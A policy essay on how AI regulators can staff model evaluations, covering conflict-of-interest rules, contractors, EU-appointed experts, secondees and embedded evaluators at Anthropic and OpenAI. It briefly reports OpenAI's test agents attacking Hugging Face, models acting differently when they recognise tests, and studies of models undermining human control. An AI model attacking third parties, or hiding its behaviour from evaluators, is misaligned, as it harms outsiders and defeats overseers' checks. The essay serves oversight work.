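The British and EU rules let officials block a move, but they depend on officials being willing to do so. The EU can forbid a job if it relates to work the person did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. An AI evaluator's next job would nearly always relate to the old one, so the Commission could find grounds to restrict many of its evaluators' moves. Recruits would benefit from knowing in advance which jobs it would actually forbid.

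Rotation and paired inspections are mostly matters of management. A regulator can move inspectors to different companies every few years to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect. This takes more work in AI than in laboratories, because an evaluator who changes developers has to learn a new company's tools and systems. If a regulator rotates its evaluators quickly and also bans them from later joining any company they have tested, they may soon have no developer left to work for. A ban that covers only companies for which they had lead responsibility in their last year would avoid this.

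A cheaper option is to pair each former employee of a developer with someone who has no connection to that company. If an evaluation already needs four people, pairing adds no staff. Both members should record their conclusions separately before discussing them, since otherwise a junior colleague may defer to the one who knows the company. The regulator should still keep recent employees off their former company's cases until a waiting period ends, and use pairing after that.

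Regulators can also check for signs of bias. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures its inspectors' objectivity and independence each year as part of a review of its reactor inspections, according to GAO. An AI regulator would have too few evaluations to draw firm statistical conclusions about one person, but it could have a second team review a sample of closed cases, including cases the first team decided not to act on, which the SEC study could not cover.

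### Whether strict rules drive recruits away

The main objection to strict rules is that they shrink an already small pool of candidates. Some evidence suggests that government employees care about their freedom to move. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, found an unusually large number of American officials with salaries just below the threshold above which they face extra restrictions on later jobs. In the agencies most exposed to industry, about a third of regulators seemed to respond to the threshold, and they gave up roughly 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay below it.

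This partly supports the objection. The regulators in the study accepted slightly lower pay to avoid the restrictions, but they had already taken government jobs, so the study does not show how many people would turn down a government job because of them.

An unpaid ban could cost an AI evaluator far more than 5 per cent. At the midpoints used earlier, a researcher at AISI earns about £205,000 a year less than one at Anthropic, or £410,000 less over two years. If the researcher then had to spend a year in another job at the AISI salary before joining any developer, the total loss would rise to £615,000. With no job that year, it would be £725,000. Many candidates would go straight to Anthropic instead.

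Paying people during the waiting period would remove much of the objection. Suppose 10 per cent of 55 evaluators leave each year, half of them join developers, and the regulator pays each of those who do for six months at a salary of £110,000 a year. This would cost about £150,000 a year before pensions and payroll taxes, compared with the £2.7 million the regulator would spend on technical allowances for all 55. The cost would be lower if the ban covered only companies where the person had recently led evaluations or enforcement. Some researchers would dislike losing six months in a field that changes quickly, but the regulator could offer them other work, such as writing tests or training new staff.

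Rules on shares can also be strict without being punitive. In the United States, employees who have to sell assets because of a conflict of interest can apply for a certificate that lets them defer capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in permitted assets, such as government bonds or diversified funds. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, someone with a $2 million gain would defer $400,000, about two years' pay at the top of CAISI's range. Recruits who have to sell fast-growing shares will still miss out on any later increase in their value, and a few will refuse.

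Recusal puts the least burden on recruits. The burden falls mainly on the regulator, which needs enough specialists to replace those who cannot work on a particular case. A regulator that hires widely from industry should therefore count likely recusals when it decides how many people to employ. If it can't afford the extra specialists, it could recruit from a wider range of companies, universities and public laboratories, so that fewer of its experts are recused from the same developer's cases.

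## Using contractors and private evaluators

A regulator that cannot recruit enough specialists can also hire contractors, rely on experts hired by the organisations it regulates, or ask another public inspectorate to do the work.

| Arrangement | Who hires and pays | Who decides what to do about the findings | Pathogen example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator buys expertise | The regulator | The regulator | An engineer called in to examine a ventilation system | Experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model |
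| The regulated organisation hires an evaluator | The laboratory or developer | The regulator, if it has the power | Singapore's approved facility certifiers | External evaluations under the EU Code of Practice |
| One public inspectorate works for another | The public bodies, by agreement | Whichever body the law or the agreement names | HSE's inspections for Defra | None so far |

### Certifiers and shared inspectors for pathogen laboratories

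Singapore's Ministry of Health approves outside certifiers to check high-containment laboratories. A laboratory chooses and hires one of these approved certifiers to examine whether its building and equipment meet the ministry's requirements, and the ministry decides whether the laboratory may work with dangerous agents.

Laboratories in many countries also hire engineers to test their safety cabinets, the ventilated enclosures in which scientists handle pathogens. The engineers measure the airflow and check the filters for leaks. In Great Britain, employers must have such equipment thoroughly examined at least every 14 months. In the United States, the standards organisation NSF accredits individual cabinet certifiers.

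This works well because the engineer answers a narrow question using a standard method, and a second engineer with the same instruments should get nearly the same answer. It is much harder to judge whether a laboratory with sound cabinets can safely handle a particular virus, because that also depends on its staff, its experiments and what else could go wrong. Officials should make that judgement themselves, and should also decide whether to grant or suspend permission and whether to prosecute.

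HSE inspects animal-pathogen laboratories for Defra and the Scottish and Welsh governments. Otherwise each would need its own specialists, and Defra had hardly any before the Pirbright leak. Sharing an inspectorate makes better use of scarce specialists, but the governments that rely on it may lose the expertise to question its findings.

No AI regulator appears to have a similar agreement. AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, but neither was inspecting on the other's behalf. If Britain created an AI regulator, AISI could do the regulator's testing, since it already has the staff. Testing for the AI Office would be harder, because AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, who might object if it passed their secrets to a body that can fine them.

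### Experts appointed by the European Commission

The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can invite experts to apply, keep a standing list of those it accepts, and choose from the list without another selection procedure. It can also hire experts through ordinary public procurement.

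A standing list could save the AI Office months when it needs a specialist. It could also give the Office more people to choose from, because the regulation's selection rules have no citizenship condition, although a particular call could add one. A British or American evaluator who cannot join the Office's staff might therefore be able to work for it under contract.

The regulation also puts these experts in a better position than most private evaluators. The Commission specifies the access it needs and sets the deadline, and it may demand access to everything the developer's own employees can see, including source code and model weights. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

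Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment because of an objection only if it clearly proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This makes it difficult for a provider to have an expert removed for being too strict.

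The Commission has to consider past contracts, but they do not automatically disqualify anyone. An automatic ban could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports an estimate by Andrew Freedman, who leads the non-profit Fathom, that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. The Commission could exclude anyone who has recently worked for the developer under evaluation, and have its own staff check the work of experts with contracts elsewhere.

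### Evaluators hired by developers under the EU Code

Providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers that sign its safety chapter promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators.

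The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exemptions from using external evaluators. A developer does not need them if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that does use external evaluators must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards.

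Under the second exemption, a shortage of evaluators can weaken the requirement. A developer might also fail to find anyone because it started looking late or offered only a few days for the work. Before accepting the exemption, the AI Office should ask which organisations the developer approached, when, and on what terms.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom. Financial dependence is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because developers may pay the evaluators they hire. An organisation that earns 2 per cent of its income from a developer can afford to lose the contract,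 but one that earns half its income that way may have to dismiss staff if it does.

The AI Office has proposed to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations, and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* gives the main criteria:

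- Qualifications: the evaluator has expertise in the relevant field and the skills to evaluate large-scale risks.
- Independence: the evaluator is free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

The participants generally supported the proposal but asked for clarifications, including how the Office would score financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change as evaluation methods develop.

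A score would help the Office decide how much weight to give an evaluation. Setting a minimum for each criterion would prevent an expert with strong ties to a developer from offsetting those ties with technical skill. A simple average would allow this, because an evaluator with nine out of ten for qualifications and three for independence would get the same result as one with six for each. The Office should also score each field of expertise separately.

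The Office chose the participants for their experience of evaluating models or their published work on the subject, so it will presumably score some of them. That was probably unavoidable in such a small field, but it is a good reason for the Office to make the final decisions itself. The requirements would apply only to evaluators hired by developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded from the workshop's scope experts appointed by the Commission, so the same organisation could face different tests of independence when working for OpenAI and for the Commission.

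### What American laws and pledges ask of auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

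California has therefore started to regulate auditors before deciding what an adequate audit involves. A registry makes evaluators easier to find, and the state could use it to publish their qualifications and interests. But being listed does not show that someone can test a model. Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warn in their guidelines that evaluating AI properly can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. A useful registry would list the areas in which each evaluator has shown competence.

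In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's report on the accord mentions no minimum qualifications for the auditor. A company could keep this promise by hiring either a highly skilled team or a general consultancy with little experience of AI models.

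Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot easily tell which firms can do the work. He would build an accreditation system first. He and the other practitioners Fathom interviewed may benefit from such a system, and Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, but their complaint is consistent with the gaps in the Californian laws and the accord.

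Accrediting AI evaluators would be harder than accrediting the people who certify safety cabinets. Cabinet certifiers can be examined on a standard test, but Brown says no firm standard defines sufficient testing of an AI system. For now, an accreditation body could check an evaluator's experience, conflict-of-interest rules and ability to find faults in a sample report, but it could not guarantee that two accredited evaluators would reach the same conclusion.

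### How much assurance an AI audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors rigorously verify AI developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. These audits would be much more demanding than most outside evaluations today, and the auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information.

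They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident people can be in an audit's conclusions:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
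- Level 3 is not yet technically or organisationally possible. Auditors at the higher levels take less for granted and examine more of a company's systems and decisions.
- Level 4 is also not yet possible. Auditors at this level could rule out serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Most outside assessments currently fall short of even Level 1 because they use only public information and products. Developers usually give evaluators more access only under individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public. The developers can then strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published.

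Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a larger market for audits. But their criticism of current practice also applies to the kind of work their own organisations do, so commercial interest is probably not the only reason for it.

Someone who tests a model for biological risks can contribute to a Level 1 audit, but a Level 2 audit also needs people who can examine information security, interview staff and understand how a company makes decisions. Few organisations will have all these skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or use subcontractors. The regulator would then need to know who did each part of the work and check that the subcontractors, too, are independent.

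A regulator can also do more with the findings of an evaluation than a private auditor can. If an evaluation shows that a company's records are incomplete, the AI Office can use its powers to demand the rest, while a private auditor may only be able to note the gap in its report.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Evaluators have already investigated an accident, as inspectors do in other industries. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so METR had at most about five weeks to investigate.

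According to METR, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one investigator would need about 1,170 hours to read them, or 146 eight-hour working days. The evaluator in the earlier staffing example has only 132 days available a year. To read everything within five weeks, METR would have needed about six people working on it full time. Investigators can sample the messages or search them with software, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

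METR's work shows that outsiders can investigate a serious AI incident in weeks, whereas recruiting a new inspector would take months. But METR has no legal powers and relied on OpenAI to provide evidence. An HSE inspector can compel a laboratory to do so, but if OpenAI had refused, METR could only have declined to publish, or published and said what was missing.

METR also depends on developers for its future work, although it takes no payment from them beyond free use of their models and computing power. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but a regulator using its findings would have to take them into account.

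### What contractors cost

Contractors are useful mainly because a regulator can pay market rates for a short time without changing its own salaries. Suppose a private evaluator charges £2,000 a day. A Level 5 researcher at AISI costs about £128,000 a year including pension, or about £970 a day if they spend 132 days a year on evaluations. The contractor costs about twice as much per day. But if the regulator needs a particular specialist for fewer than 64 days a year and has no other work for that person, the contractor is cheaper.

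The difference is larger when many models appear at once. In the earlier example, the regulator was short of the equivalent of seven full-time evaluators for six weeks. Contractors could fill the gap with 210 days of work, for £420,000. To fill it with permanent staff, the regulator would need about 12 more evaluators, because each spends only 60 per cent of their time on evaluations. They would cost about £1.5 million a year, although they could do other useful work after the rush.

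These savings depend on preparation. If the regulator starts looking for contractors after a model appears, it has to negotiate a price, check them for conflicts of interest and arrange security vetting while the model is already in use. It would do better to agree terms with several organisations in advance and arrange any clearances their staff need.

Using contractors does not increase the number of experts, at least in the short term. If an evaluation firm hires a biologist from the AI Office and then contracts that biologist back to the Office, the Office pays more and Europe has no more biologists than before. A firm can still make better use of a rare specialist by lending them to several regulators during the year. This is probably why outside engineers work well for laboratory ventilation, since one engineer can test equipment at many laboratories. An AI regulator needs general model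 evaluation all year, so it makes more sense to employ people directly for that work.

There may also be fewer good auditors than the number of AI researchers suggests. As Fathom points out, one group of experts understands evidence, professional scepticism and independence, while another understands how AI systems fail. Auditors from a large accounting firm may be careful but miss a badly designed test, while testers from an AI laboratory may be excellent but keep poor records. A regulator can put people from both groups on a team, but each evaluation then requires more people.

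### When evaluators depend on the developer

The main objection to evaluators hired by developers is that they have a reason to please their customers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator can stay in favour without lying, by choosing an easier test, describing a fault in milder words or leaving a doubtful result out of the report.

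Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares private evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for the ratings and could effectively shop around for the one they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed this idea.

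A common fund would help, particularly if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. But it would not remove the dependence that METR has disclosed, because a developer can punish even an evaluator it does not pay by refusing access to its next model. Evaluators need a right of access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill, like the one the Commission's experts have. Those experts may still hope for a later contract with the developer, so the Commission should ask them to accept a waiting period before working for a company they have evaluated.

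Developers also control the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, had reduced the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model and agreed to complete it in five business days before the model's release, but it received only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations that several organisations have adopted, evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

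An evaluator with four days instead of 20 can run fewer tests and has little time to investigate strange results. Adding people helps only slightly, because they still need to learn how the model works and wait for the results of one test before designing the next. A regulator should therefore treat a short evaluation as weaker evidence, however good the evaluator is, and ask the developer why it allowed so little time.

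Voluntary rules on conflicts of interest help but leave gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers, rules out evaluators who are owned by a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or receive any payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are sensible for other evaluators too, but they do not cover the hope of being hired again, which may influence an evaluator just as much.

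*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AEF-1, arguing that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluation organisations may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A regulator can deal with the employment and funding problems by requiring wider declarations, but it can do less about future access unless it has the power to grant that access itself.

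O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do only the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done only for show. Both could be right, since developers can do the minimum if the law only requires a report, but have a reason to hire someone competent if the regulator can reject poor work.

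### Why the regulator must be an intelligent customer

An "intelligent customer" has enough in-house expertise to specify, understand and check the work it buys. The term is used in Britain's nuclear industry, where operators must keep this ability even when contractors do much of the work. A regulator needs the same ability whether it hires an evaluator itself or receives a report that a developer paid for.

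The specification matters because a contractor can run an evaluation competently and still not test what the regulator needs to know. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten. If an evaluator runs the task five times, there is a 59 per cent chance that the model fails every time. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Someone at the regulator has to know that five failed attempts are very weak evidence that the model is safe, and demand more runs before the contractor starts work.

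Developers currently make many of these choices themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that someone must decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena argues that access to a model will not be enough if the AI Office has to judge it by the company's own definitions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would help the Office ask better questions, but the Office would still need staff who could tell whether a choice was reasonable or just convenient for the developer.

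Officials should see a contractor's raw results, including failed runs, and repeat some of the tests. A summary may leave out a detail that changes what the results mean, such as a safeguard that was switched on during the test. If the regulator's staff get a very different result, they need enough skill to work out which team made the mistake.

This expertise becomes even more important if the evaluation leads to a fine. Under the European Commission's regulation, a developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and its outside technical experts can examine the documents behind them, subject to confidentiality rules. Those experts will look for weaknesses in the test. By then the contractor may be working for someone else, and the Commission's officials will have to explain why they relied on the result.

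The work of supervising contractors therefore limits how many of the regulator's posts contractors can replace. Suppose contractors carried out all 60 evaluations in the earlier example. If the regulator's staff spent 20 days specifying and checking each one, and fully repeated one in ten, they would have 1,920 days of work a year. That would take about 15 evaluators, compared with 55 if the regulator did everything itself. If contractors did only half the evaluations, the regulator would need about 35 evaluators, including seven to supervise the contractors. Splitting the work this way would cost more in salaries than contracting it all out, but it would give the regulator's staff far more practice in testing models.

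## Using secondees, expert panels and embedded evaluators

A regulator can also borrow experts. A secondee works for the regulator for a fixed term but keeps a post with their home employer, while a panel member typically works for the regulator a few days a year. Some AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. All of these arrangements can be much quicker than recruiting permanent staff, but the experts continue to depend on someone other than the regulator.

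### How the United Nations borrowed weapons inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM needed people who knew how to make such weapons, most of whom worked for governments. It had no time to train its own experts, so governments lent it scientists, engineers and military specialists, and usually kept paying their salaries.

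David Kelly, a microbiologist from Britain's defence laboratories at Porton Down, led UNSCOM's first biological inspection in Iraq in August 1991. For four years Iraq denied having made biological weapons and said that its plant at Al Hakam produced animal feed. UNSCOM's specialists did not believe this, and traced imports of nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. A generalist could have checked whether Iraq had import records, but it took someone who had grown bacteria to see that the quantities were far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk. In August, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, it also admitted putting them into bombs and missile warheads.

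The governments that lent experts to UNSCOM also wanted intelligence about Iraq. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. Secondment was only part of the problem, since UNSCOM also relied on governments for information about hidden sites and would have done so no matter who paid its inspectors.

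In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, whose inspectors were UN employees. The UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, and the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but did not want his inspectors to supply any in return. UNMOVIC also trained a roster of outside experts, who kept their ordinary jobs until it called them up on UN contracts.

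Some UNSCOM veterans complained that the new inspectors lacked experience. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. Searches after the American-led invasion found no stockpiles of biological weapons either, so the change of employer does not seem to have made the inspections less accurate. This is weak evidence, because UNMOVIC had less than four months in Iraq and could use UNSCOM's archives.

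### Secondees from governments and companies

The European Commission regularly borrows officials as seconded national experts. The home employer, normally a public body, keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission adds a daily allowance. Secondments usually last up to two years at first, and the Commission can extend them to four. While seconded, experts must act only in the Commission's interests and may not take instructions from their home employer.

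Secondment lets the AI Office avoid both the slow recruitment competition and the limit on permanent posts. A national body that already tests AI models, such as the institute France set up in 2025, could lend it someone who needs little technical training. But France also has a developer of general-purpose models, Mistral. Governments with the best experts to lend will often have a developer to protect, so the Office should keep such secondees off cases involving companies from their own country.

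No AI regulator appears to take secondees from frontier developers or to publish terms for doing so. The Next Web reported that Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher who was to lead CAISI, had already left the company, so he was not a secondee. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets American agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations, but not from ordinary companies.

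Regulators in other fields borrow staff from industry. Britain's Takeover Panel, which supervises bids for public companies, has long taken secondees from law firms, accountancy firms and investment banks. It can keep secondees away from their own firms' cases because it has many firms to draw on and many bids to supervise.

An AI regulator would find this much harder. A secondee from OpenAI could not work on OpenAI's cases because of loyalty to the company, and Anthropic would object to a competitor's employee examining its methods. The secondee could still usefully design tests, build software or teach inspectors how developers train models, but this wouldn't solve a shortage of people to carry out evaluations.

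The regulator might still be tempted to take secondees from developers, because the developers would go on paying their salaries. At the salary midpoints used earlier, a developer would pay £315,000 a year for a researcher who would earn £110,000 at AISI. Ten secondees would give the regulator more than £3 million a year in free labour from the companies it supervises, which might make it hesitate to upset them. A regulator that takes secondees from developers should keep them out of enforcement, publish their names and duties, and reimburse their employers at its own pay rates.

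### The scientific panel and Article 92

The AI Office's scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by early August 2026, according to the European Commission. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to help with testing and evaluation.

Panel members can raise alerts about dangerous models and also take part in evaluations, because the Commission may appoint experts under Article 92 from the panel as well as from its standing list. A panel member appointed this way gains access that an ordinary adviser does not have.

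However, the panel adds little to the Office's workforce. If each member gave ten days a year, the resulting 600 days would match the work of between four and five full-time evaluators and cover only five of the 60 evaluations in the earlier example. Members with other jobs might also be unavailable when several developers release models at once. The panel will probably be most useful for difficult questions on which one specialist can help within a day or two, such as whether a test result justifies restricting a model.

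### What embedded evaluation is meant to add

In a call for participants published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission describes embedded evaluation as giving qualified independent evaluators from outside a developer "employee-like access" to its internal models, systems, staff and documentation. The evaluators use this access to assess large-scale risks over an extended period. The definition does not specify who chooses or pays them.

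An evaluator who tests a model just before its release sees only how it behaves in the test. Such results are hard to generalise to other settings, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason, including to a model's internal workings. An evaluator inside the company could also look at how a model behaved during training and how employees used it.

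The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Its questions include:

- Qualifications: what embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline criteria for external evaluators, how to take account of confidential work, and who might grade them.
- Access: whether they should see unreleased models, training data, internal logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and how to settle disputes over scope.
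- Duration: whether they should work continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals.
- Publication: what they may publish, and when a developer may remove or delay material.
- Independence: whether individual evaluators should rotate and observe waiting periods between jobs.

The call cites the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter and a white paper by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, as examples of work on embedded evaluation. It also refers to principles published by Apollo Research. The Office particularly wants proposals from organisations that have done embedded evaluations or soon will. These organisations know most about the practical problems, but they have an interest in rules that favour them, so the Office should give at least as much weight to proposals from people who do not expect to sell evaluations.

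### What Anthropic has pledged and done

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch training, talk to staff and verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments. But it was still working out many of the details. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five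 years.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture for in-house safety evaluation does not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with a frontier developer. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a separate partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work, although it favours pooled or government funding in the long term. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the Forum's letter on the day the evaluation partnership was announced, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

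Anthropic plans to use several evaluators at once, and Accenture may work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In September, Anthropic was discussing a role for METR, which would fund its own work. METR has since published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development, although it is unclear how much of that work its staff did inside the company. Accenture's team does not appear to have published any findings yet.

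This money may make it harder for governments to recruit. If the two companies spread their investment evenly over time, they would together spend at least $400 million a year, several times what AISI or the AI Office started with. Some of it may go towards training new evaluators, whom regulators could later recruit, but in the short term Faculty will be looking for the same people as AISI.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

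OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. The table summarises what each organisation will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
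| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

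Apollo's team alone could do about 440 days of work in four months, at 220 working days a year. That is substantial compared with the 720 days a year that the regulator in the earlier example spent on each developer. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could do far less on site. They had three people at OpenAI for six days, or at most 18 days of work, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

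Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its assessors have far less access than OpenAI employees. The assessors can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

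The most worrying restriction is on access to employees, because they know which problems a company's documents leave out. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

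Employees may also be afraid to talk. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three researchers regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Their dispute with OpenAI may colour their view, but Transluce's description of its own access supports them on this point. Thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a check that Anthropic lists among the purposes of embedding.

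The rules on publication are better, though uneven. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish results about internal models. Both can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Transluce will also give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

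These terms give evaluators somewhat more freedom than an earlier exercise did. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers shared their most capable internal models and decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Reuters reported that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

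Reuters also reported that the talks had covered barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it would quickly use up a scarce workforce. If ten developers each had a team of six all year, they would need 60 people, more than the 55 evaluators in the earlier example. A regulator would then have to recruit from whoever was left or wait for evaluators to finish their terms.

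### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and has long assigned at least two to each operating site. With about 54 sites, that makes at least 108 inspectors, not counting those who cover for absences. They watch the plant's daily work, attend meetings, check equipment, and call in specialists from elsewhere in the agency when needed.

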